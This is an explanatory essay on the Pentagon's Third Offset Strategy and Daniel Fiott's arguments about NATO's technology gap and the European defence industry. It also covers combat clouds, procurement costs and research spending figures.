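# Daniel Fiott on the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy and Europe

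## The Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, 2014 to 2016

Daniel Fiott is a political scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who studies European defence, especially its industry and military technology. In "Europe and the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy" (2016) and "A Revolution Too Far?" (2017), he examined the implications for NATO's European members of a new American plan to regain a military lead through technology. He now heads the Defence, Investment and Innovation programme at the university's Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy, and was a senior analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies from 2016 to 2022, according to the centre's page about him, *Daniel Fiott*.

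US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset Strategy in November 2014 under the heading of the Defense Innovation Initiative. Its main advocate was Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from mid-2014 to mid-2017. In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a study for the research institute RAND, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) identify three parts of Work's thinking: advanced technology such as artificial intelligence (AI) and unmanned systems, new military organisations and ways of fighting to go with it, and a decision to treat China and Russia as strategic competitors. They add that calling the two countries competitors at all was still somewhat heretical in Washington in 2014.

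### The first two offsets

An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's military advantage by competing where one is stronger, usually in technology. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels in April 2016, Work argued that matching a rival tank for tank and soldier for soldier costs too much, and that democracies should not keep armies that large. He said the United States had twice found an alternative during the Cold War.

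The first offset was under President Eisenhower. In *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, a speech given in Washington in January 2015, Work said Eisenhower reckoned that NATO would need 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones. Western Europe was still rebuilding and Washington wanted to balance its budget, so Eisenhower cut military manpower and relied on nuclear weapons, in which the United States had a large lead. Engineers had learned to make warheads small enough for use on the battlefield. One of them, the Davy Crockett, was about the size of a football, and the Army planned to give it to battalion commanders.

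In *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, Work told Manea (2018) that Soviet planners adapted by arranging their forces in successive waves, or echelons. These would break through NATO's front at one point and let a fast armoured group drive deep into the rear. The planners expected the alliance to hold back its nuclear weapons once Soviet troops were among NATO's own. The Soviet Union also caught up in nuclear arms. By the 1970s any use of a battlefield nuclear weapon risked a general nuclear war, and the threat to use one was no longer credible.

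In 1973 the Pentagon therefore began a study of the alternatives, the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program. It recommended conventional weapons accurate enough to hit their targets almost every time. Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, assigned DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to combine such weapons with new sensors in a project called Assault Breaker. Airborne sensors would find the second and third Soviet echelons far behind the front. Command posts would quickly turn the sightings into target data, and missile units and aircraft would release guided anti-armour munitions over the columns before they reached the fighting. Stealth aircraft also date from this period.

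Work calls such an arrangement of sensors, command posts and weapons a battle network. He traces the idea to the British air defences of 1940, which combined radar, underground command posts and Spitfires. But the pilots still had to fight at close range with unguided guns. Guided munitions removed that limit because their accuracy did not fall with distance. A smaller army could now break up a larger one from far away without nuclear weapons.

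A test in New Mexico in 1982 went well, and in 1984 Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, declared that such conventional weapons could have roughly the effect of tactical nuclear ones. By then the US Army and Air Force had built a doctrine called AirLand Battle around the technology. NATO adopted a related concept, Follow-on Forces Attack, for striking the echelons behind the front. In each of his speeches to the allies, Work returned to that concept.

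The Pentagon used this history in 2014 to promote a third offset, so it deserves some caution. Gentile and colleagues point out that the labels "First" and "Second" Offset came into use only after the events, and that Work's team knew the value of a historical narrative. The Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody can prove that either offset would have stopped an invasion. Ogarkov's statement is good evidence that the technology worried Soviet commanders, which is most of what deterrence requires, but it is weaker evidence for Work's larger claim that the second offset helped to end the Cold War.

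### Why Washington sought a third

For some years after the Cold War, only the United States could fight this way on a large scale. After watching it defeat Iraq with relative ease in 1991, China and Russia set out to build their own battle networks and guided weapons. Work (2015) gave a second cause in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech in Washington that December. He said that fourteen years of war in the Middle East had held the Pentagon's attention and that its programmes had been slow to respond.

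Planners call the resulting problem anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of missiles, air defences and other weapons to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or to limit their movement within it. It matters more to the United States than to most countries because American forces usually fight overseas. Work said that to enter a region, American forces would have to pass through long-range missile fire as dense and accurate as their own, which is the anti-access half of the problem. Once there, they would face an opponent with equally advanced weapons, which is the area-denial half. They would have to deal with both under heavy cyber and electronic attack.

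Shawn Brimley and Loren DeJonge Schulman, two analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the consequences in War on the Rocks' *Sustaining the Third Offset Strategy in the Next Administration*. Air bases and large ships near an adversary, safe enough for decades, come within reach of precise long-range fire. The spread of guided weapons also undermines a basic assumption of American planning, that better troops and equipment will beat larger numbers. If the other side has both the numbers and the precision, better troops and equipment no longer make up for being outnumbered.

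Most of this reasoning started from China and the Pacific. Work's European example was eastern Ukraine, where Russian units combined small drones with massed artillery. Ukrainian commanders told the Americans that shells arrived within minutes after they used their radios. Russian jammers disabled the fuses of artillery shells and cut off satellite navigation, which made Ukrainian drones crash. In January 2015 Work had already said that Europe might need a different strategy from the Pacific, so he preferred to speak of "offset strategies" in the plural.

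### Work's five components

Work proposed AI and autonomy as an answer. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out tasks without step-by-step human control. In Brussels he explained it using the example of a family car. A driver who switches on cruise control delegates to the car the authority to hold a set speed, and one who uses automatic parking delegates more. On this view, autonomy comes in degrees, and the practical question is which decisions people hand over to the machine.

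Human-machine teaming means people and autonomous systems working together so that each does what it does best. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, gives another name for it, "centaur warfighting". Work set out five components in the December 2015 speech, with examples of each:

1. Learning systems handle large amounts of data, or situations too fast for a person. Work's example was Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system, which calculates where each incoming missile will land and holds its fire if the spot is empty ground. He also expected such systems to give early warning of covert operations like Russia's in Crimea.
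2. Human-machine collaboration uses computers to help people decide. Work cited a chess tournament of 2005 in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines. His military example was the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which processes information from all around the aircraft and displays it in front of the pilot's eyes.
3. Assisted human operations give the individual soldier electronic help. Work compared them to the warning a car sounds as it drifts out of its lane, and foresaw wearable electronics, displays in the soldier's field of view and perhaps exoskeletons. He set them apart from "enhanced" operations, which he said adversaries were pursuing and which frightened him.
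4. Human-machine combat teaming has crewed and uncrewed systems carry out an operation together. The Army's Apache helicopter already worked with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton. Work wanted to go further and have one commander direct a whole swarm.
5. Network-enabled weapons share data and keep working under cyber and electronic attack. The example here was the Small Diameter Bomb, which engineers were modifying to find its target without satellite navigation.

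The items on the list stayed the same afterwards, though their descriptions changed slightly. By September 2016, Work was describing assisted operations as plugging every pilot, soldier, sailor and Marine into the battle network (*Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions*, 2016), a broader aim than giving them gadgets.

A "learning network" was to connect all five. Work imagined a salvo of seven missiles against a group of warships. One flies high, observes how the ships defend themselves and reports anything new. A learning machine works out a response and passes it to the mission commander, who changes the software of the next seven missiles before launch. Work admitted that many people inside the department doubted anyone could perfect such a network or protect it from attack, but he thought it possible with careful design and defences that could learn.

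Work told his Brussels audience that, under the American approach, humans would always make the decisions on lethal force. He made an allowance for missile defence, because nobody can sort through sixty incoming missiles in time. In that case, a person decides to defend and the machine follows its program. He was less consistent in describing the weapons in the fifth component. In his December speech he first called them "semi-autonomous" and then, within a few minutes, "autonomous" in his summary.

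### Commercial technology and fast followers

The earlier offsets relied on government-funded technology, while most of the new technology came from companies with civilian customers. CNA, an American research organisation, treats this as the main difference between the Third Offset and its predecessors. In January 2015 Work listed commercially driven fields including robotics, advanced computing, biotechnology and 3D printing. In his Brussels speech he pointed to self-driving cars and AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go.

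When the Pentagon chose guided weapons in the 1970s, it knew that the Soviet Union could not copy the electronics behind them. But anyone can buy commercial technology, so Work expected "fast followers" to imitate whatever the United States did. He said he could live with that as long as the United States and NATO were "fast leaders". He liked to compare the situation with the years between the world wars, when every major army had access to radios, aircraft and tanks, and the advantage went to those who combined them best.

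The strategy depended on how quickly the armed forces could find new technology, test it and reorganise around it, because it could not rest on a secret invention. The Pentagon therefore courted Silicon Valley and promised to reform how it buys equipment. Robert Work also planned for the strategy to have a shorter life than the first two offsets, each of which had lasted for decades against a single opponent. The United States now faced several, including North Korea, Iran, Russia and China, so he proposed to keep updating the strategy, with some technologies ready in about five years, others in the 2020s and research to prepare for the 2030s.

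He did see one lasting advantage, or at least a head start, in American service members, who had grown up with digital technology in a democracy and whose commanders trusted them to act on their own initiative. Authoritarian states, he guessed, would distrust their soldiers and move towards full automation. He called this a hypothesis, and he had little evidence for it, only the Soviet plan for a fully automated strike system and a remark by Russia's chief of staff about robotic units.

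### The money

The Pentagon first put figures on the Third Offset in its budget proposal for 2017. It requested $3.6 billion for that year and $18 billion over five years, Inside Defense reported. The five-year total averages $3.6 billion a year, so the plan included no real growth after the first year. The Third Offset made up about 0.6 percent of the $582.7 billion that the U.S. Department of Defense requested for 2017. Walton (2016), in *Securing the Third Offset Strategy*, describes the $3.6 billion as research and development funding. If all of it was, it made up a twentieth of the department's proposed research and development spending, which the Congressional Research Service (2017) put at $72 billion.

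More than $6 billion of the $18 billion was for classified projects. Over $3 billion was for weapons and concepts, including upgrades to existing weapons, to counter Russian and Chinese A2/AD in air combat and in strikes on surface targets.

The budget had no line titled "third offset", so analysts decided for themselves what to count. Brimley and Schulman, who approved of the strategy, counted nearly $500 million for larger stocks of precision munitions, changes that would let existing missiles hit ships, and a longer Virginia-class submarine with 40 launch tubes instead of 12. They also included undersea drones and an uncrewed tanker to extend the range of carrier aircraft. They found no comparable investment for ground forces. In Maucione's *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President* (2016), Katherine Blakeley of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments complained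 that people attached the label to anything high-tech. By the article's narrower count, the Pentagon was investing only about $1 billion.

On either count, the money was for experiments. Work described many small bets and demonstrations, from which the next administration would choose the few worth backing on a large scale. Much of the hardware that analysts could identify in 2016 was also much more conventional than the technology described in the speeches. It consisted of more and better missiles, and submarines to carry them.

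### What Work asked of the allies

Work presented the strategy to allied audiences three times in fifteen months. In January 2015 he spoke in Washington alongside General Jean-Paul Paloméros, who led NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which was responsible for the alliance's future forces. Work asked the allies to avoid duplicating one another's work and to specialise in what each did best, suggesting undersea technology, mine warfare and advanced missiles as possible fields. He wanted them to develop operational concepts jointly, as NATO had done with Follow-on Forces Attack. He also linked the allies' fear of a technology gap to their budgets, urging them to meet the target NATO had adopted in Wales the previous September of spending 2 percent of national output on defence.

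At the Royal United Services Institute in London in September 2015, he spoke more frankly about differences between allies. Some, like Britain, had the means to join American forces in the most demanding operations. Others could contribute new concepts or cheaper technology, and the United States would help them find roles suited to each nation, according to Defense News' *Human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015). He also asked allies to innovate with interoperability in mind, so that their forces could share data, follow common procedures and fight together. Moon (2015), in *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting*, reports that he praised Britain as one of only four NATO members then meeting the 2 percent target.

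The Brussels speech of April 2016 followed a meeting with representatives of all 28 allies and contained his most specific proposal. He suggested that NATO might set up a common network of artillery, rockets and conventionally armed ballistic missiles, within the range limits of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Any soldier in the alliance could call on the network for support. He thought it would convince Russian planners that an attack could not succeed. He again asked for a successor to Follow-on Forces Attack, and for members to keep modernising their forces and reverse the recent decline in their defence spending.

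These requests concerned doctrine, roles and budgets far more than access to American technology. Six months after the Brussels speech, Martin Quencez wrote in a policy brief for the German Marshall Fund (2016) that Europeans still did not know what Washington expected of them. He wanted the Pentagon to set up a framework for discussing technology transfers. He observed that the Europeans could not ask the United States to stop investing, and that the United States could not expect them to pay more to keep up.

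## Fiott's argument about the technology gap in NATO, 2016 to 2017

Fiott had written about the European side of the problem earlier in 2016, in the RUSI Journal, and returned to it in the Journal of Strategic Studies in 2017. Fiott's *Publications List* (2025) gives the first article's length as six pages and the second's as 21. Both are behind paywalls, so the publicly available sources for his argument are the journals' summaries and two free essays from around 2015, one for the think tank Friends of Europe and one for the website Vocal Europe.

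The Third Offset Strategy matters for alliance politics and for Europe's defence industry, according to the one-sentence summary of *Europe and the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy*. "A Revolution Too Far?" argues in its abstract that the United States may widen the technology gap within NATO by turning new commercial technology into military power. It adds that whether European governments, firms and armed forces join the effort will depend on politico-military and industrial considerations.

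### The steps of the argument

The technology gap is the difference between what American and European forces can do because of their equipment. The Third Offset could widen it only if the Pentagon managed to put commercial technology to military use, which was far from certain in 2015. A brief that November from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) described a cultural gulf between the Pentagon and technology companies, so wide that an agreement between them would resemble an international alliance. Some traditional arms manufacturers were also struggling with the change. Analysts disagreed about how new the strategy was. Louth and Moelling, in *Technological Innovation, the US Third Offset Strategy and the Future Transatlantic Defense* (2016), called it a step change in military innovation, while Quencez thought it was as much an acceleration of existing trends as a transformation.

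Fiott's argument also depended on European forces falling behind, although Work expected even America's rivals to copy the technology quickly. In the Vocal Europe essay, Fiott accepted that European firms were inventive but saw the weakness in governments. They were investing less in defence research, and their procurement systems might be too slow and expensive to benefit from commercial discoveries. On this view, Europe could have access to the same technology as the United States and still end up with older equipment.

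In *Europe's need to invest in defence research and innovation*, Fiott named lasers, autonomous robots and unmanned swarms as the technologies that could widen the gap. Much of his concern there was political, because the United States was shifting its attention to Asia and Europeans needed to give it a reason to keep investing in NATO. He thought defence innovation could raise Europe's standing in the alliance. In the Vocal Europe essay, he described technology as a possible "political buy-in" and noted that Europeans had so far contributed mainly promises about spending and troops for places such as Afghanistan.

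Fiott did not say that Europeans would stay out of the strategy, but he wrote that Europe would have to take innovation much more seriously if it wanted more than a doctrinal and operational role. The allies could have given Work the new concept of operations and the national specialities he asked for and still fallen further behind in equipment.

In April 2018, the Congressional Research Service reasoned the same way in *Transatlantic Perspectives on Defense Innovation*. It told the US Congress that a technology-driven American strategy could undermine interoperability or political cohesion if the allies did not keep pace. Like Fiott's argument, this is a conditional forecast and does not show that the gap had grown.

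### The gap before the Third Offset

The notes to "A Revolution Too Far?" cite a long debate about earlier versions of the gap. In one of the main contributions, *The NATO Capabilities Gap and the European Union*, Yost (2000) defined it as the sum of many gaps, some in technology but most in investment and procurement. He traced them to the Cold War, when most European armies planned to fight where they were stationed, while the United States bought the transport aircraft, tankers and ships to fight across an ocean. After it ended, many European governments kept large conscript armies, which left little money for equipment.

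The differences became obvious in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks over Kosovo. European and Canadian pilots flew nearly half the strike missions, mostly in the later weeks, after the weather improved. They depended on American aircraft for almost everything else.

| Part of the 1999 air campaign | American share, from figures in Yost |
|---|---|
| Strike sorties | 53 percent |
| Support sorties (refuelling, command, suppressing air defences) | 71 percent |
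| Weapons delivered | over 80 percent |
| Air-to-air refuelling sorties | over 90 percent |
| Intelligence requirements met | about 95 percent |

On average, each European strike sortie needed three American support aircraft. Some allied aircraft also had no equipment for encrypted radio, so command aircraft had to send them information over unencrypted radio, where the enemy could listen. American forces relied more and more on a secure network closed to the allies. To move a message off that network, staff had to certify it for release, copy it to a disk and carry the disk to a computer on another network.

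Yost also reported the objections. French officials argued that European firms had the know-how and that their governments had simply spent less. Some British and French observers thought the campaign exaggerated the gap because the Americans had insisted on fighting from 15,000 feet with precision weapons, which suited their own forces. By one French estimate, Europeans acting alone would have lost 20 to 30 aircraft and accepted the loss. Yost agreed that one campaign could not settle the matter, but noted that the same pattern had appeared in Iraq in 1991 and Bosnia in 1995. He also doubted that anyone knew how many losses European publics would tolerate.

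A decade later, Farrell and Rynning's *NATO's Transformation Gaps* (2010) found that the gap across the Atlantic was becoming less important. The United States had adjusted its plans for high-technology warfare, and some European allies had invested heavily in equipment, doctrine and new organisations. Another gap was deepening between allies that sent forces to distant wars such as Afghanistan and those that concentrated on their own region. The article also draws on a survey of 2,460 students at the NATO School in Oberammergau in 2007 and 2008. In it, 66 percent believed that information technology would profoundly change military operations, so resistance among officers does not seem to have been the main obstacle. *A Transformation Gap?* (2010), a book of six national studies edited by Terriff, Osinga and Farrell, also found that the European allies varied enormously.

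In June 2011, eleven weeks into NATO's air campaign in Libya, US Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that NATO had become a two-tiered alliance. He was giving his farewell speech in Brussels, *Reflections on the status and future of the transatlantic alliance*. Every member had voted for the operation, but fewer than half were taking part and fewer than a third were willing to strike targets. Many of the rest stayed out because they lacked the means. An air operations centre designed for more than 300 sorties a day was struggling to launch about 150 and needed extra targeting specialists, mainly from the United States. Several allies were running short of munitions. Yet Norway and Denmark, with 12 percent of the strike aircraft, had hit about a third of the targets.

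Gates disagrees with Farrell and Rynning less than it first appears, since both accounts describe a Europe in which a few countries could keep up and many could not. The shortages in Libya were also fairly ordinary, because Europe knew how to make bombs and train targeting staff but had not paid for enough of either. Fiott's argument is about a further gap, in software, data and autonomous machines, on top of shortages the allies had known about since at least 1999. This gap would probably have appeared within Europe too, because Britain could afford to follow the Americans much further than most European countries could.

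### The combat cloud

A debate in spring 2015 illustrates the practical effects a wider gap could have. In Defense News' *For NATO, a Cloudy Future* (2015), General Denis Mercier, then head of the French Air Force and about to take over NATO's Allied Command Transformation, said the future combat system was a network to which aircraft with and without pilots could connect, "not an aircraft". Officers call this network a combat cloud. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, asked how a coalition flying French Rafales, European Typhoons and American F-22s and F-16s could share the data from each aircraft's sensors.

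Suppose an American F-35 flies ahead of a Typhoon and a Rafale and detects a mobile missile launcher. The F-35 is hard to see on radar, so it can get closer than the other two aircraft, but one of those two is to fire. The F-35 has to send the launcher's position, how accurate that position is, and when it detected the launcher. The Typhoon and the Rafale have to report where they are and what weapons they have left, so that a commander can choose between them and avoid sending both. All this requires compatible radios, a common message format, encryption that every aircraft can use, and permission to share the data.

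If the Rafale cannot connect, its pilot may still get the position by voice, but more slowly and with less detail, and the launcher may have moved by then. A cautious commander would give the Rafale a different task or leave it out. The others may also suffer, as they did over Kosovo, if they have to contact it over an insecure channel.

NATO already had a data link for such exchanges, Link 16, but Deptula said that modern jets were collecting more data, of more kinds, than it could handle. Alan Shaffer, a senior Pentagon research official who was moving to a NATO post, wanted common standards above all, because the alliance had to combine weapons from 28 nations. If each nation used its own data format, there would be 378 pairs of countries to connect, while with a common standard each country would have to adapt its equipment only once.

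Permission to share data is harder to arrange than the radio link that carries it. Deptula proposed "multilevel security", software that would recognise which countries were involved and release data accordingly. An F-35 might then share its best sensor data with a British aircraft but withhold it from a Romanian one nearby. Mercier considered such flexible levels essential for each nation to keep its sovereignty. But the Romanian pilot would have a poorer picture of the battle, however good the radio. More European spending would not fix this part of the gap, because it depends on what data the US and other governments agree to release. Deptula complained that bureaucracy delayed sharing even with countries that already had approval.

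Autonomous systems increase the number of machines that have to connect. Defense.info's *The Combat Cloud at the Heart of the Future Combat Air System* (2019) describes the Franco-German-led plan for a future fighter, in which drones called remote carriers would fly ahead to jam air defences, detect targets and relay information to pilots and ground commanders. If one F-35, one Typhoon and one Rafale each brought four drones, there would be fifteen aircraft to coordinate instead of three. Unlike a pilot, who can use judgement, a drone that loses contact needs instructions written beforehand. Allies in a coalition have to agree on those instructions, above all on whether the drone may fire. Autonomy can also reduce the load on the network, because a drone that analyses its own images can send a short report instead of the video.

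None of this had to divide the alliance. Shaffer thought other nations would follow an American lead if the Americans were open about it, and Deptula said NATO could take charge of the concept. But progress has been slow. After the plan for the joint fighter failed, Mercier told The Wald Brief, in *Sorry Maverick, It's Combat Cloud Time*, that the failure was almost an opportunity, because the partners had been about to define an aircraft before taking full account of advances in AI. The newsletter suggests connecting upgraded Rafales and Eurofighter Typhoons through a common cloud and adding the first drones from around 2030, fifteen years after Mercier's original briefing.

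### Whether Europe needed the same strategy

Luis Simón, a colleague of Fiott's at the Institute for European Studies in Brussels, asked which parts of the American plan suited Europe in "The 'Third' US Offset Strategy and Europe's 'Anti-Access' Challenge" (2016). He conducted 23 interviews for the paper with American and NATO officials and American defence experts. He had written with Fiott before, and he thanks both Fiott and Yost for their comments.

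Simón argues that Europeans, like the Americans, can deal with A2/AD in two ways. They can try to defeat the missiles and sensors that keep them out, or they can hedge by adopting strategies that rely less on free access and more on asymmetric warfare. The mix they need depends on geography, how advanced their opponents are, and their own technology and political limits. He concludes that Europe's approach should differ somewhat from the American one.

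In the Pacific, American forces would have to cross an ocean to reach the fighting. Estonia and Latvia, by contrast, border Russia, so allied territory lies within range of Russian missiles, and troops stationed there before a war would not have to fight their way in. In North Africa and the Middle East, Europeans mostly faced less advanced opponents. So a long-range stealth drone designed for the Pacific might be a poor use of a small European budget in either region.

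If Simón is right, some of the gap that worried Fiott is harmless, because Europeans have no reason to copy equipment made for a different war. Yost had already noted that such comparisons tend to treat American forces as the only standard of excellence. But European and American units would still have to exchange data whenever they fought together, even with different equipment. Simón's argument therefore weakens the case for matching American weapons more than the case for interoperability.

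Few European governments considered these options. In his German Marshall Fund brief, which drew partly on a workshop in Paris in June 2016, Quencez gave several reasons besides the vagueness of American expectations. European leaders were preoccupied with the war in Ukraine, the refugee crisis and terrorism, and saw China mainly as a trading partner. Many governments were uncomfortable even discussing how to project military power. Ministries with small budgets wanted innovation that would help with current operations. It was also unclear where the discussion should take place, since NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the European Commission and the European Defence Agency all had some claim to it, and the British vote to leave the EU had just complicated matters.

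These obstacles may be among the "politico-military considerations" in Fiott's abstract. Quencez expected a two-tier partnership and eventually the end of joint operations between American and European forces. He advised Europeans to discuss the strategy among themselves first.

### Whether the allies could divide the work

That prediction is probably too strong. NATO operated for decades with a much wider gap in nuclear weapons, since most European members had none and relied on the American arsenal. Yost observes that American resentment of European dependence had never been great enough to endanger the alliance. Work's suggestion that allies specialise presupposed that differences in equipment were manageable. Over Libya, the Danes and Norwegians showed how much a small force could do with the right training and weapons. Yost quotes a British expert who called the gap "irrelevant" as long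 as Europeans could deal with the threats they actually faced.

Yost described two ways of dividing work between the allies that could do damage. In one, Europeans supply the troops for operations with a high risk of casualties while Americans provide intelligence and strike from a distance. In the other, the EU takes on peacekeeping and leaves the demanding wars to the United States. In 2020, experts at the Italian institute IAI still expected that European forces could end up with secondary tasks if they fell behind. Autonomous weapons would make the first arrangement harder to defend in public, because Americans would be risking machines while Europeans risked soldiers.

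Control of operations is another source of friction. After the Kosovo war, the American air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, complained that the United States provided 70 percent of the effort but had only one of 19 votes. He thought it should have offered to win the war for the allies on condition that it ran the campaign. Many Europeans felt that the United States had run the campaign anyway, and Yost thinks their frustration helped to produce the EU's first plans for its own military force.

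The greatest weakness of a division of labour is that American forces may be needed elsewhere. Over Kosovo, the United States used more than 40 of its roughly 95 available Prowlers, the aircraft that jammed enemy radar, and moved aircraft and crews from as far away as Japan. French officials said that a raid would have been cancelled without American jamming. Yost warned that a war in Korea or the Taiwan Strait would draw such forces out of Europe. The Third Offset increased this concern because the Pentagon was designing its new equipment largely with China in mind and would want it in the Pacific first. Europeans might then be unable to strike well-defended targets, since a RAND study covered by SDQuébec (2020) found that their older jets, which have no stealth, could not get close enough without being shot down.

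## Fiott's argument about European defence firms, 2017

European governments could not easily replace those older jets, because each generation of combat aircraft costs far more than the last. Bellais and Fiott (2017), in *The European defense market*, trace the problem to how governments and arms companies deal with each other. The article is free to read, so it gives a fuller picture of Fiott's industrial argument than the abstracts of his two main articles.

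Fiott's co-author, Renaud Bellais, was a researcher at the French engineering school ENSTA Bretagne and gave an Airbus email address. Airbus builds military aircraft and would be an obvious candidate for the EU research money that he and Fiott recommend. But they expect the coming changes to hurt established firms such as Airbus most.

### The follow-on principle

Bellais and Fiott take the term "follow-on principle" from the political scientist James Kurth. Under this principle, a government orders each new weapon as the successor to a similar one, usually from the same company. France started work on the Rafale fighter in the late 1970s, when its predecessor, the Mirage 2000, was only entering production. France wanted to keep a modern fighter in service and preserve the industry that could build one. Bellais and Fiott add in a note that the decision was not strategically or technologically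 necessary.

The arrangement suits both sides. The ministry places a new order to keep the design team busy, because a team is hard to rebuild once it has broken up, and the company proposes a replacement based on technology it already masters. The new model may be much better than the old one, but a maker of fighters will propose another fighter and is unlikely to suggest a cheap drone that could do part of the job.

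This becomes expensive as the technology matures. The main technologies in today's weapons date from between the 1920s (aeronautics) and the 1960s (electronics), and engineers made the easy improvements long ago. Further improvements need more complicated equipment, which causes more trouble in development. Bellais and Fiott call this a "cost plateau" and cite an estimate that an extra 5 to 10 percent of performance adds 30 to 50 percent to the cost.

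If an air force with a budget for 100 aircraft switches to a version that performs 10 percent better and costs 30 percent more, the most favourable combination within those ranges, it can afford 77. Multiplying number by quality makes those 77 equivalent to about 85 of the old aircraft. If the new version performs 5 percent better and costs 50 percent more, the result is 70. This calculation is crude because a slightly better radar can decide an air battle, which is the argument air forces make for paying the higher price.

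A 1985 calculation cited by Bellais and Fiott found that the real unit cost of major weapons had risen by 6 to 13 percent a year since the Second World War. At 6 percent a year, the price roughly doubles in 12 years, so a budget that only keeps pace with inflation buys 50 aircraft instead of 100. At 13 percent, it buys 23. Later studies put the rise at 4 to 8 percent a year, at which the same budget would buy between 40 and 62 aircraft.

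Smaller orders raise the price again because the company has to recover its development costs from fewer sales and its mass-production methods become wasteful. Norman Augustine, a former head of the American arms company Lockheed Martin, extrapolated from this trend and joked that by 2054 the entire US defence budget would buy one aircraft, which the Air Force and Navy would have to share.

Rising prices alone do not prove that the follow-on principle is to blame, because opponents improve their weapons too and any supplier would have to respond. Bellais and Fiott find more direct evidence in reports by public auditors in France, Britain and the United States. These show that governments repeatedly chose unproven technology, at the risk of late delivery, when most of their military requirements did not call for it. The American auditors criticised the Pentagon for starting production before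 key technologies were ready, and Bellais and Fiott regard the F-35 as the typical case.

### Why commercial technology does not fit

Bellais and Fiott wanted arms companies to look outside their own industry and concentrate on integrating technology instead of producing it all themselves. Robotics and AI come mainly from firms with civilian customers, as Work had also stressed. Bellais and Fiott also expected new production methods such as 3D printing to reduce the large upfront investment that keeps newcomers out of the arms business. Fast, adaptable companies could then compete for contracts that had always gone to the same few suppliers.

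The purchasing system makes disruptive technologies hard to adopt, because a major weapon takes 10 to 30 years to procure and these technologies usually emerge much faster. A ministry that specifies a drone's computer at the start of a 15-year programme will receive an obsolete one. To avoid that, it has to leave room in the contract for components that nobody has invented yet, and it is hard to agree a price for those.

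In ministries, senior officers also decide which ideas go forward, and secrecy is normal. Many commercial companies instead practise open innovation, in which people throughout the firm combine their own ideas with ones from outside. Ownership is another source of conflict, because a software company that sells the same product to civilian customers needs to keep the rights to it, but armed forces dislike sharing such rights.

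Some technology firms did not want defence work. When Google bought Boston Dynamics, a robot maker that DARPA had funded, it made sure that none of its new robotics projects served DARPA programmes. It also pledged never to seek military contracts, according to Fiott's 2016 article, which Bellais and Fiott cite. Despite this pledge, Google later worked on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. After its employees objected, it announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the project, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Defense Innovation*.

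The Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015, Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), to win such companies over. It later added branches in Boston and Austin. Zoe Stanley-Lockman described its beginnings in a 2015 brief for the European Union Institute for Security Studies. DIUx had 12 employees, $1.75 million for its first year and $5 million a year until 2019, so it could make introductions but had little to invest. Venture capitalists offered start-ups more money with fewer conditions. Even the uniforms and acronyms put people off, and Stanley-Lockman thought the lack of interest might be impossible to overcome.

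She was too pessimistic about that. Lappas reports in *Adapting, not copying* that the office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, has a budget of about $1 billion and has funded 450 prototypes. A company whose prototype succeeds can move on to a production contract without another competition, and the armed forces have bought $1.7 billion worth of the resulting products. Start-ups will evidently work for the Pentagon if the contracts are quick enough, but $1.7 billion over about a decade is very little for a country that spent around €845 billion on defence in 2024. The unit also cannot support companies for long while they wait for large orders, so the established contractors have kept most of the business.

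The nearest European equivalent is the Hub for EU Defence Innovation, which the European Defence Agency opened in 2022. It has no budget of its own, and Lappas counts three contracts from its first two full years.

### What Europe spent on research

Bellais and Fiott argue that research money is useful only above a certain threshold. Studies they cite suggest that a country needs more than a decade of investment to transform its forces with a new technology. If it invests too little to keep up with the leaders, it might as well not invest at all. European governments were dividing a small sum among many national programmes, so much of the money was probably below that threshold.

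Their evidence is a chart of European spending on defence research and technology from 2005 to 2014. This spending covers basic and applied research and demonstrations, but not weapons development. The figures below come from the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2006-2016* (2017), whose research series begins in 2006.

| Year | Research and technology, € million | Of which joint projects, € million | Joint share |
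|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2,661 | 385 | 14.5 percent |
| 2008 | 2,487 | 452 | 18.2 percent |
| 2010 | 2,079 | 262 | 12.6 percent |
| 2012 | 2,124 | 207 | 9.7 percent |
| 2014 | 2,100 | 185 | 8.8 percent |

Bellais and Fiott understate the decline after the 2008 financial crisis by describing it as slight. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2014* (2016) reports a fall of 32 percent between 2006 and 2014, after inflation, and calls it "rather dramatic". By 2014, research and technology received about 1 percent of defence spending, half the target ministers had set in 2007. The decline in joint projects is less certain, because several governments stopped reporting figures for them in 2012.

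Spending has recovered strongly since then. EU countries spent €6.5 billion on research and technology in 2025, according to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026). Total research and development spending, which includes weapons development, was €17 billion, and the agency expects €20 billion in 2026. Total defence spending grew to €418 billion, and the share spent on research and technology rose to 1.6 percent, still below the 2 percent target.

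Governments have put much more of the new money into equipment than into research. They spent about three times as much on equipment as on research and development in 2014, and nearly seven times as much in 2025. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2014 figures include Britain and some governments count development costs as part of a purchase. A simpler explanation for the change than the follow-on principle is that, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, governments had urgent gaps to fill and bought what was already available.

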